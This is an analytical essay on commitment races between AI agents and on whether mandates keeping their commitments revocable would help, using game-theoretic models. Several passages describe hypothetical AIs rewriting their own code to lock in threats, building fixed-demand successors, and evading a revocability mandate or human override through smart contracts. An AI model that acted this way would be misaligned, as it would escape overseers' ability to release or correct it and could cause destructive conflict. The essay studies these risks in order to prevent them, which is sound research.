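# Do commitment races justify keeping AI agents' commitments revocable?

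## Commitments, threats and what it means to keep them revocable

In a commitment race, each party gains by binding itself before it learns what the others will do, although all of them would do better if all waited. Two parties may bind themselves to demands that add up to more than there is to divide, and then neither can retreat. The idea grew out of the study of bargaining and nuclear strategy. Daniel Kokotajlo applied it to AI in a 2019 online essay, *The Commitment Races problem*, which argued that advanced AI systems could make devastating commitments far more easily than people can. One proposed remedy is to keep AI agents' commitments revocable, so that someone can undo those that turn out badly. Whether that would help depends on why parties gain from binding themselves.

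In bargaining, a commitment is an act that binds an agent to a later action, either by removing its other options or by making them worse. It is credible when the other party believes the agent will follow through. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, defines both terms similarly. A commitment is irrevocable if neither the agent nor anyone overseeing it can undo it. All other commitments are revocable, including those that an agent can withdraw only by accepting a penalty, within a time limit or under stated conditions.

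### Chicken and the thrown steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both lose most if neither does. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) models a crisis between two states the same way in his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, and his numbers also fit the drivers. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

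| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Each driver does best to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will drive on. If the two are alike and neither can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each drives on one time in five. At that rate, driving on earns 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × (−5) = −0.2 on average and swerving earns 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × (−1) = −0.2, so neither driver gains by changing. They both drive on, and crash, one time in 25.

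Now suppose that B unscrews the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while A is watching. B can no longer swerve, so only the right-hand column is left, and A has to choose between −1 and −5. A swerves and B gets 1, so B has won by giving up an option. In Slantchev's version, an army burns the bridge behind it. He says this works only if the other side can observe the sacrifice and nobody can reverse it. If A doesn't see B throw the wheel out, B loses the ability to swerve without giving A a reason to.

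But A can do the same, and if both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, the cars crash. Even sensible drivers will sometimes take this risk. Suppose each driver decides whether to throw the wheel before seeing what the other has done, and they play the ordinary game if both keep their wheels. In the balanced outcome between two similar drivers, each now throws the wheel with probability 3/13. Crashes rise from 1 in 25 to 1 in 13, and each driver's average payoff falls from −0.2 to about −0.38. Both would be better off if their wheels were welded on, but neither wants to be the only one with a welded wheel, because the other driver would then throw his and win every time.

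### Dividing a pie

Chicken allows only two moves, but most bargaining is about amounts. The standard model for amounts is the demand game, in which two parties simultaneously name shares of a pie of size 1. If the shares add up to 1 or less, each party gets what it named. If they add up to more, the demands are incompatible, and in the simplest version both parties get nothing. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), the economist Rohan Dutta writes the excess as z₁ + z₂ − 1, where z₁ and z₂ are the two demands, so demands of 0.7 and 0.5 exceed the pie by 0.2. Dutta also lets a party back down from an incompatible demand, with a penalty subtracted from its payoff.

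Any exact division of the pie is stable once both parties expect it. If one party will certainly demand 0.9, the other's best reply is to demand 0.1, since a tenth of the pie is better than nothing. Likewise, the best reply to 0.5 is 0.5, and the best reply to 0.1 is 0.9. The rules of the demand game therefore don't determine who gets what, and a party that can visibly fix its demand first can choose the division. Demands can also clash without either party being greedy. If one holds out for 0.5 and the other for 0.55, each believing its share is fair, and neither can move, both end up with nothing.

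### Schelling's argument

The classic account of commitments and threats is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. His central claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

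Schelling's example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000 and can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would now rather walk away than pay $17,000, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. Schelling saw the same tactic in union officials who stir up their members until no negotiator could accept less than $2 an hour, and in governments that negotiate under a law the legislature won't reconvene in time to change. A principal can also send an agent with instructions that nobody can change, as long as the other side knows they can't be changed.

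Schelling saw the danger too. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, and two bargainers there who negotiate by post. Signing a letter binds its writer, but the other bargainer learns of the commitment only when the letter arrives. If their letters cross in the post, there is no sale. Schelling added that people who recognise this risk will be warier of committing at all. The Chicken numbers partly support him, since the drivers keep their steering wheels most of the time, but they still throw them out often enough to leave both worse off.

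The problem is most acute with threats. A threat is a conditional promise to do something that would harm the target and also leave the threatener worse off. A union that threatens a long strike over a few cents wants management to believe it would strike, but it does not want to strike, even after management refuses. Once the threat has failed, it has no further purpose, and Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment, though they will disagree about how. This is the basic argument for revocability. But he also pointed out that if the target can see such a way out beforehand, the threat is less credible.

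Making commitments revocable weakens threats, which may be welcome, but it also weakens promises, because both depend on the committed party being unable to back out. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. It looks like a burden, but it allows the company to borrow money, because nobody lends to a borrower who can walk away from the debt. One difference between promises and threats matters for any rule about revoking them. The person who receives a promise can safely hold the power to release the promiser, since she will use it only when release suits her, whereas the target of a threat would release the threatener at once.

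### What software changes

Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Software might provide such a way. An AI agent able to edit its own program could delete the option of giving way, which is what Kokotajlo meant when he wrote in *The Commitment Races problem* that an AI could "just alter the code". It could also build a successor with a fixed demand and have it negotiate instead, a possibility mentioned in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which covers research on avoiding conflict between AIs.

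A third route, the smart contract, already exists. It is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that carries out its own terms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a survey of the technical systems that agents will need around them, describes how one agent could promise to pay another by publishing a smart contract that the second agent can check for itself. This works only for what the blockchain can register, so an agreement about the condition of a building needs somebody to report on it.

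A commitment that is easy to make is not automatically credible. Game theorists have studied agents that show each other their source code before they play, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this can fail if the other party cannot inspect all of the code or the owner changes it after the inspection. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä points out that modern AI systems are large, messy networks that even their makers cannot fully read. She thinks humans may turn out to be better at convincing each other than independently trained AIs are, because humans share an evolutionary history and adapted to living with one another. She also suspects that promises will be easier to make credible than threats, because proving an intention often takes some cooperation from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that it is serious.

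Her exception is the crude automatic device, which suits destructive threats but few other commitments. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the leadership could no longer order it. Leskelä remarks that the Soviets hardly mentioned it to outsiders, so it probably did little to deter them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* draws a more general worry from such machines. Some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives anyone who wants to make them a reason to hand the decision to an AI.

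Some agents might not need a device to commit themselves. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen at the outset, even after learning facts that make another action look better. Suppose it judges, before meeting anyone, that the best policy is to refuse all blackmail, because blackmailers who foresee a refusal won't bother. If someone blackmails it anyway, it refuses, even though giving in would now leave it better off. Kokotajlo likened becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. It is unclear how a rule about withdrawing commitments would apply to these, since there may be no separate act of commitment to withdraw.

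### Four rules under one name

A revocability mandate is a rule set by a developer, deployer, platform or state that an AI agent's commitments must remain revocable. "Revocable" could mean at least four things, with quite different effects.

The simplest rule would let the agent withdraw from a commitment whenever it judged that best. This is like welding the steering wheel in place so that the driver can't throw it away. If both drivers are subject to the rule, neither can win by throwing a wheel, and the crash rate falls back from 1 in 13 to 1 in 25. Some crashes remain because Chicken is dangerous even without commitments. A driver who is subject to the rule loses to one who isn't. An agent that can drop any commitment at will also has trouble making promises that others can rely on.

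When a commitment can be withdrawn for a penalty, how revocable it is depends on the size of the penalty, as Schelling's house buyer shows. If the house is worth $20,000 to him and the seller has meanwhile committed to a price of $18,000, a buyer who would forfeit $5,000 by breaking his own commitment walks away, and there is no sale. If he would forfeit only $1,000, he buys the house and still comes out $1,000 ahead. But the smaller forfeit would also have given him much less bargaining power, because a seller who had not committed to a price could have held out for nearly $19,000. A penalty low enough to let people escape from a clash gives them correspondingly little advantage, and a high enough one makes the commitment effectively irrevocable.

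With a waiting period, an agent announces a commitment that becomes binding only after a set time, and the agent may withdraw it before then. If each letter in Schelling's example had taken effect a week after delivery, both writers would have read the other's demand while they could still change their own. They would still have had to settle which of them should give way. Each letter would become fully binding after the week, so a waiting period still allows lasting promises and lasting threats.

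The last version leaves the agent bound but gives a human the power to release it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes two of the mechanisms involved: an oversight layer, through which a person or a trusted system can reject an agent's action, and rollbacks, which void or undo an action already taken. How credible the commitment remains depends on what the other party expects the human to do, because that party can try to bargain with whoever can release the agent. Schelling noticed this weakness in his buyer's bet, since the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that standing, not rank, should decide who has the power to release the agent.

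Having an override also doesn't mean that people will use it well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to stop it, but they trusted the system. The American bomber force of the Cold War planned more carefully for what would happen if nobody acted. Slantchev describes how crews in a crisis flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so that a communications failure would not start a war.

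Wherever AI agents might bind themselves, a rule that keeps their commitments revocable raises three questions. The first is whether it would stop the clash once two parties have made incompatible demands. The second is whether it would also remove the reason to race, since a party may still gain by committing first if the other expects it to be slow to withdraw. The third is how much the agents would lose because nobody relies on their promises and because counterparts without such a rule have an advantage over them.

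## Two AIs that lock in different ideas of fairness

Schelling's two bargainers clash because their letters happen to cross in the post. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo worries about agents that have a reason to send their letters as early as possible, before they know who will read them. He described the essay's claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, but it makes a definite argument in six steps.

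1. Some agents look only at the consequences of their choices from now on. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment once it learns of it, if resisting would cost more.
2. Among such agents, each therefore gains by committing first, and loses by learning of another's commitment while it is still free to give way.
3. AI systems can make commitments cheaply and credibly.
4. So they will commit early, while they still know little about each other.
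5. Some of the commitments they make in ignorance will be incompatible.
6. If nobody can undo those commitments, the result is a conflict that every party would have paid to avoid.

Kokotajlo calls the agents in step 1 consequentialists, but he uses the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do, so "narrow consequentialist" is a better name. Such an agent ignores whether someone maliciously made its present options bad. He describes these agents as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation restrains them in everyday cases, since an agent that gives in today may have to do so again tomorrow. He thinks this restraint fails when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little. Repeated dealings don't guarantee safety either. If one player will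 punish any departure from its preferred division, and the other knows this, the other may do best to accept that division every round.

The argument depends heavily on step 1, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and decision-making, replied that capable agents would not give in like this and so would have no reason to race. Step 3 is also open to doubt because, as Leskelä points out, even the makers of modern AI systems cannot fully read them.

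### What "first" means

Kokotajlo uses "first" and "later" to refer to stages in what each agent has learned, not to clock time. A narrow consequentialist adapts its choices to the commitments it has learned of so far, regardless of when the other party made them.

Suppose one company builds an agent in 2030, and the agent studies the world for five years without committing to any demands. In 2035, another company builds a second agent. In its first hour, before reading anything about the older agent, it commits to demanding 80 percent of whatever the two may one day have to divide. When they meet, the older agent learns that the newer one cannot change its demand, and accepts 20 percent. The newer agent had the advantage of moving first, even though it was built five years later, because the older agent learned of its demand while still free to give way.

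So knowing more can put an agent at a disadvantage, even if it learns only by thinking. It might work out from general principles that agents like the newcomer will demand 80 percent, and lose its position as a result. Kokotajlo considers this pressure especially strong in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate and each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. An agent can't bluff if others can predict its reasoning, and the longer it thinks before committing, the more it risks discovering a demand it will then give in to.

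He compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can end the game by taking the larger share of a pot that grows each time someone passes. Both do well if they keep passing long enough, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, the agents in a commitment race would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each is tempted to stop learning a little earlier than the rest.

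### Fighting over 5 percent of a pie

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, and then each modifies itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference and end up "locked into all-out war".

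He gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how little the two AIs might disagree about. Suppose A and B divide a pie of size 1, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. A's utility, meaning how much it values the outcome, is its share x. B's utility is √(1 − x), the square root of its own share, so a quarter of the pie is worth half as much to B as the whole pie.

The Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' utilities, with each utility measured relative to what that party would get without a deal. Here the product is x√(1 − x). It is largest when 2(1 − x) = x, so A gets 0.667 of the pie and B gets 0.333. At that point, moving a very small amount of pie from B to A raises A's utility by the same percentage as it lowers B's.

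The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum utility and makes that fraction as large as possible. Each party's maximum is 1, the utility of getting the whole pie, so the solution is where x = √(1 − x). A gets 0.618 of the pie and B gets 0.382, which gives each of them 61.8 percent of its maximum utility.

If A insists on the Nash share and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 0.667 + 0.382, or about 1.05, so they are fighting over about 5 percent of the pie. Either one would lose about 7 percent of the utility it is holding out for by giving way. If neither gives way, they lose the whole pie and also suffer whatever damage the punishments do.

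The two AIs clash only because each holds the view of fairness that favours itself. If A had instead adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution, they would have demanded 0.618 and 0.333, and at worst 5 percent of the pie would have gone unclaimed. Agents that chose their idea of fairness with bargaining in mind would tend to choose the one that favours them, although agents that choose before they know anything about each other may not be able to tell which one that is.

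Greater intelligence would not obviously resolve the disagreement. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both pick an outcome where neither party can gain without the other losing, treat the parties alike, and give the same answer whatever units each party uses for its utility. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the properties on which they differ. With the Nash solution, removing options that nobody would have chosen never changes the outcome, but improving the options can leave one party worse off. The reverse is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Each solution has a principle behind it, and an agent can understand both perfectly and still have no reason to give up its own.

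The gap can also be much wider than 5 percent. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) calculates how far apart the two solutions can get when each party's utility runs from 0 to 1. An example of the extreme case is a pie of which B can use only half. The Nash solution then splits the pie equally, which satisfies B completely, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third. If A insists on two thirds and B on half, their demands exceed the pie by a sixth. Other ideas of fairness can lead to more extreme splits. In the original example, the utilitarian solution, which maximises the sum of the utilities, would give A three quarters of the pie.

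### Agents that learned different norms

Two agents can lock in conflicting ideas of fairness without racing to commit first. Stastny and colleagues had in mind two companies that each train an agent to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on what counts as fair. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose between two options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Matching on the first option gives them 4 and 1, and matching on the second gives them 2 each. An agent that cares about the total prefers the first option, and one that cares about the worse-off party prefers the second.

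They trained agents with learning methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired agents that had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these pairs typically cooperated. In games like the one above, pairs that had learned the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that had learned different ideas did much worse.

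The researchers then gave some agents a set of acceptable norms and let them switch when a counterpart seemed to be following a different norm rather than cheating. In the matching game, coordination now failed only when the two agents' sets had no norm in common, which is a point in favour of revocability. But an agent willing to follow either norm ended up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insisted on. The researchers regard this trade-off between avoiding clashes and avoiding exploitation as fundamental.

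These were small games in which the agents knew each other's payoffs, so they provide little evidence about how often such clashes would happen in practice. They do show that an agent can hold a fixed position without making an explicit commitment. Training had fixed these agents' norms, and a revocability mandate limited to explicit commitments would not have covered them.

### Kokotajlo's replies to objections

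The most natural objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that they would have a reason to wait and think, but that the wish to influence others would push them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best, perhaps before they were wise in all the relevant ways. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how early they would commit or how often they would clash.

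In a variant raised in the discussion under the essay, an agent could attach conditions to its commitment, for instance that it will punish bullies unless it learns that it has misjudged them. Kokotajlo answered that thinking of the right exceptions takes a long time. Meanwhile the agent may realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it whatever it does, and if it makes an exception for that opponent, it has given in. This is a problem for any mandate that lets agents withdraw only on stated conditions, because someone has to write the conditions before knowing which ones will be needed.

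Another objection is that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, so there is no reason to expect AIs to be worse. Kokotajlo gave several reasons why they might be, besides how easily software could bind itself, even to punishing a single offence forever. Some AIs would be hard to retaliate against. Reputation might also restrain them less, partly because they might not expect to meet many other powerful agents who would exploit a known weakness. And people do sometimes have ruinous fights, especially where there is no government, so it would not be enough for AIs to do only as well as people.

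He also considered whether an AI that fell for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for so many similar bad arguments that it could never hurt anyone. He hoped so, but didn't want to count on it. His caution seems right, since an agent can be competent at most things and still make this mistake.

Kokotajlo thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, though he did not claim they were the default outcome. He also thought that if we built an AI with good values and it got into fights with other value systems, we could end up wishing we had built one with a pointless goal.

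### Refusing to look

A commenter on the essay raised a different difficulty, which is that a commitment gains nothing unless the other party learns of it, and the other party can refuse to learn. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold so as not to see the other throw out the steering wheel. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out a wheel. The commenter also suggested adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, which would tell a driver about the swerve without revealing whether the other driver still had a wheel.

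Kokotajlo accepted that this makes the situation messier, but not that it ends the race. He argued that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to one with only a blindfold. Which equipment is better therefore depends on what each driver expects the other to bring, and both can guess wrong and crash. He also pointed out that refusing to look is much like a commitment, because the blindfolded driver binds himself to act on what he already believes, hoping the other driver will notice and adjust.

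An experiment in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) supports this last point. Pairs of people in Copenhagen played the demand game for 100 points, with player A naming a demand before player B did. If B sees A's demand, A can ask for most of the points and leave B to choose between the remainder and nothing. But B could decide beforehand not to look. When A knew of this decision, fewer than 40 percent of B players refused to look at first, but more than 85 percent refused by the end of the 15 rounds. B players earned more in rounds when they refused (46.3 points on average, compared with 31.2 when they looked), because both players then usually asked for 50.

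In another version, A did not know whether B would look. A players asked for about 60 points, B players who had refused to look asked for about 49, and the demands often clashed. Refusing to look without A knowing now earned B 21.4 points on average, compared with 33.7 for looking.

In theory, commitment can be fragile even when nobody deliberately looks away. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second mover's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. A second mover who is already sure what the first will do dismisses any surprising observation as an error, so the first mover can't gain by doing something else. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found the same loss in many standard games when looking slightly lowers the second mover's payoff. But they also found that commitment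 regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational, and *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory test of Bagwell's claim, found no support for it among experienced players. If AI agents also reason imperfectly, the difficulty of observing commitments may not protect them much.

The 2025 online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) revived the blindfold idea. It argued that an agent can easily resist influence from agents it has no contact with by not simulating them until it has made its own commitment. Within days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that this was easy. The post still offered a more modest proposal for cases where both sides have raced and their commitments overlap a little, for example by 5 percent. It was meant to stop a small overlap from escalating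 into disaster.

### Two places where revocability could help

A revocability mandate could break the argument at step 6, by releasing the parties after they have clashed, or at step 2, by removing the advantage that made them hurry. It might well do one without the other.

Release after a clash works well in the pie example. Suppose A and B discover that their demands are incompatible, and each can now either insist or accept what the other has left for it. They are back in a game of Chicken, with these utilities (A's first):

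| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 0.618, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 |
| A insists | 0.667, 0.577 | 0, 0 |

If neither AI can tell what the other will do, in equilibrium each insists about 7 percent of the time, and they fight about one time in 200. Without the power to withdraw, they were certain to fight. Fights become so rare because an AI loses much less by giving way than by fighting. When B can use only half the pie, the demands overlap by more, and by the same calculation the AIs fight one time in 12.

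This assumes that the agents want to withdraw. An AI that has altered itself to punish bullies may be free to stop but not want to, in which case someone else needs the power to release it. The release also has to come before the punishment, since withdrawing a commitment does not repair the damage the AI has already done by keeping it.

Removing the incentive to race is harder, because it depends on what the counterpart believes. Suppose B learns that A has fixed its demand at two thirds. If B thinks A can never withdraw, B takes the remaining third, and A has gained by committing early. If B knows that A can withdraw freely and would do so to avoid a fight, A's demand is only an opening position that B has no special reason to accept, so A gains nothing by hurrying.

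But if A can withdraw and B doesn't know it, B gives way just as it would to an irrevocable commitment. A then gets the benefit of a binding commitment without the danger, since it can back out if B turns out to be committed too. A secret mandate to keep commitments revocable might still prevent some fights by letting agents back out, but it would encourage the race that leads to those fights by making early commitments more attractive.

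But knowing about the mandate doesn't help B if A can evade it, for instance through a successor or a smart contract that its overseers can't cancel. If B suspects this, it can no longer treat A's demand as an opening position. A would then gain by evading the mandate before it learned whether B had done the same, so the agents would race to evade the mandate instead. A would also find it hard to prove that it hasn't evaded the mandate, because it would have to disclose everything it has built or signed, whereas proving that it has made an irrevocable commitment only requires showing that one commitment.

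Even a mandate that is public and impossible to evade has to cover both sides, because a side that can't bind itself is at a disadvantage against one that can, just as a driver whose steering wheel is welded on loses to one who can throw the wheel away. In the pie example, A would lose only 5 percent of the pie if it alone were covered. In the Chicken game between two states, a state that alone was covered would lose 1 instead of possibly winning 1.

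## Bargaining models in which commitments can be undone or can fail

Many real commitments are only partly binding. A party to a contract can pay the penalty and leave, and a person who can override a commitment may or may not do so in time. Economists have modelled such cases since the early 1980s, mostly to study wage talks and diplomacy, and their models can be used to test a requirement that AI agents' commitments stay revocable. The results differ, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what happens after two parties make incompatible demands.

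### Stick or back down

Most of the models add a second stage to the demand game. If A's and B's demands clash, each party decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stick to its demand or back down. A party that backs down alone gets what the other's demand leaves, minus a penalty for going back on its word. If both back down, they meet in the middle and both take the penalty. If both stick to their demands, they get nothing.

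Suppose A demands 0.7, B demands 0.6, and backing down costs either of them 0.1. A's payoff comes first.

| | B backs down | B sticks |
|---|---|---|
| A backs down | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.3, 0.6 |
| A sticks | 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

This is Chicken again. If A's cost of backing down rises to 0.5, backing down while B sticks would leave A with 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is worse than nothing, so A sticks whatever B does. If B knows this, B backs down and ends up with 0.2. A high cost of backing down helps A just as throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver. A revocability mandate reduces this advantage by keeping the cost low.

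### When neither side knows whether the other is stuck

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, was the first to analyse this game formally. In his version, the parties make their demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. After the demands clash, each learns how much it would lose, but not how much the other would. For example, a minister may announce a red line without knowing how angry voters would be if she crossed it. Both parties may then demand a lot, each hoping that only the other will find it worthwhile to back down.

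Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, proved Crawford's main results again in a simpler setting. Each party's cost of backing down is drawn independently. It is zero with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it is more than the whole pie is worth, so the party won't back down. For any q, there is an equilibrium in which the parties make incompatible demands and deadlock with probability q², the chance that neither will back down. So deadlock remains possible even if each party can nearly always withdraw.

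The other result is more awkward for a mandate. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, because at least one party would gain by departing from any safe agreement. Take q = 0.1, and suppose both parties expect to demand half. If A asks for 0.59 instead, B will still back down when it is free to, because by insisting on 0.5 it would risk getting nothing if A is stuck. A also backs down when it is free. There are four possible outcomes for A:

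- With probability 0.81, both are free and A gets 0.545.
- With probability 0.09, only A is stuck and it gets 0.59.
- With probability 0.09, only B is stuck and A gets 0.5.
- With probability 0.01, both are stuck and A gets nothing.

A gets 0.54 on average, which is more than it would get by asking for half, and B has the same incentive to ask for more. If q is above one half, both parties are too likely to be stuck for the risk to be worth taking, and an even split can be stable.

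A mandate that lowered q from 0.6 to 0.4 would therefore cut the risk of deadlock after a clash from 36 to 16 percent, but it would also make a safe even split unstable. A complete mandate, with q at zero, avoids this problem because nobody is ever stuck with a commitment.

The figures also depend on the two costs being independent. Suppose two agents rely on the same override service, and neither can withdraw while it is down. They are stuck at the same times, so after a clash they deadlock with probability q instead of q². If the service fails one time in ten, the risk of deadlock is 10 percent instead of 1 percent. Dutta found that deadlock is still an equilibrium when both parties face the same all-or-nothing cost.

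### Penalties that vary by degree

Dutta then changed two assumptions, and the risk of deadlock largely disappeared. Each party's loss from backing down could now be anything from zero to more than the whole pie, and once their demands had clashed, both parties learned both losses almost exactly. His example is the dispute between the Indian government and the activist Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Beforehand, nobody could be sure which side the public would take. Rallies and opinion polls then made it clear that Hazare would lose more by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

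In this version, the more A asks for, the less B would have left after backing down, so the more likely B is to stick. If both face the same cost and A has asked for clearly more than B, either both stick or only A backs down. Each party would therefore rather have the lower of two clashing demands, so no pair of clashing demands is stable. Dutta concluded that deadlock can't be part of any equilibrium in this case.

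When the two sides' costs of backing down are independent, he could rule out deadlock only if high costs were at least as likely as they would be if every value were equally likely. An override that nearly always works and occasionally fails completely doesn't meet this condition, because it makes most costs close to zero. If deadlock is the main concern, substantial penalties that both sides can see may be safer than an override that usually lets them back down without penalty.

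### When both sides know the costs in advance

In the basic models, there is no risk of deadlock if both parties know both costs before they make their demands. Revocability then affects only how much each party gets.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, worked out the case in which the penalty for backing down is proportional to the amount conceded. If the demands exceed the pie by d, the penalty for backing down alone is kA × d for A and kB × d for B. In any equilibrium where neither party randomises, the two demands add up to exactly 1, the size of the pie, and A's share is at least kA / (1 + kA + kB) and at most (1 + kA) / (1 + kA + kB).

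The earlier *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) has a single round of demands. If the demands are incompatible, the Nash bargaining solution determines the split, taking into account each party's cost of conceding. The model has one equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of conceding. If costs are proportional to the size of the concession, A's share is (1 + kA) / (2 + kA + kB), where kA and kB are the parties' costs per unit conceded.

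| A's cost (kA) | B's cost (kB) | A's share, Dutta | A's share, Muthoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.17 |

Dutta assumes in his proof that both costs are above zero, so for his model a zero in the table stands for a cost too small to matter.

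The last two rows describe a mandate that covers only A. Suppose that B's cost is 4 and the parties were about to split the pie evenly, but B demands 0.7 instead. The demands now exceed the pie by 0.2, so backing down would cost B 0.8 and leave it with 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. B therefore won't back down, and A, which can withdraw without penalty, takes the remaining 0.3. B can use the same tactic against any division that gives A more than 0.2. Once A's share is down to 0.2, B would have to demand the whole pie before the penalty deterred it from backing down, and A would then have no reason to give way. The mandate therefore leaves A with at most a fifth of the pie, though it doesn't cause a fight.

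Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, argues that a government does better in trade talks if breaking a promise to its voters would seriously harm the government. He also warns that the talks may fail or drag on if two governments have made incompatible promises and each would be seriously harmed by breaking its own.

When a mandate covers both sides equally, the two models have different implications for whether withdrawal should be free. In Muthoo's model, the parties split the pie evenly whatever penalty they both face for withdrawing. In Dutta's, any division is possible when withdrawal is free, and the range narrows towards an even split as the shared penalty rises. Dutta's model therefore supports substantial, equal penalties, at least if the aim is a fair division.

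But equal penalties have a drawback when the parties can try again. In his later work, Dutta let them make new demands after each deadlock, with no penalty for changing their demands between rounds. Parties agree at once if they know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for both. Others may make incompatible demands for several rounds before agreeing, starting with extreme ones and softening them over time. Higher penalties allow longer standoffs. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the pie by 10 percent, and the parties don't base their behaviour on the demands made in earlier rounds. Dutta's formula then allows up to 3 rounds of delay if both penalties are 1, which would destroy about 27 percent of the pie's value, and up to 10 rounds if both are 4, which would destroy about 65 percent.

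In this repeated game, a party still does better if its own cost of revoking a commitment rises and the other party's doesn't, so requiring only one party to keep its commitments revocable disadvantages that party as much as before.

### Locks that sometimes fail

An agent facing a penalty can still choose whether to pay it. Once it has signed a smart contract or built a successor with a fixed demand, it may have no choice left, and the arrangement ends only if somebody manages to cancel it. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) studies a case closer to the second kind, in which negotiators can bind themselves irrevocably for a small fee. If the two behave alike, they will probably deadlock. There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one party commits and takes the whole pie while the other doesn't commit.

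The same economists also consider a commitment device that can fail, so that an attempt to commit binds only with probability q. If q is below 1 and the fee is small, the only outcome left is that both parties try to commit to the whole pie, and they deadlock with probability q².

This happens because A can gain when B's attempt fails. Suppose the parties split the pie evenly if neither is bound. If B's device is certain to work, A gains nothing by committing too, so it saves the fee and gives way. But if B's device might fail, A wants to be bound when that happens, since it would then get the whole pie instead of half. B reasons the same way. The table shows the possible outcomes if both try to commit, leaving out the small fee.

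| Chance that an attempt binds (q) | Both bound: deadlock | One bound: takes everything | Neither bound: even split | Average share for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.495 |

In this model, a mandate that reduced q from 0.9 to 0.1 would cut the chance of deadlock from 81 percent to 1 percent and give each party about five times as much on average. But it wouldn't remove the incentive to commit. When B is trying to commit, A gains q(1 − q)/2 by trying as well, which is 0.045 whether q is 0.9 or 0.1. At the lower q, A's attempt is less likely to succeed, but B's is also less likely to succeed and cause deadlock.

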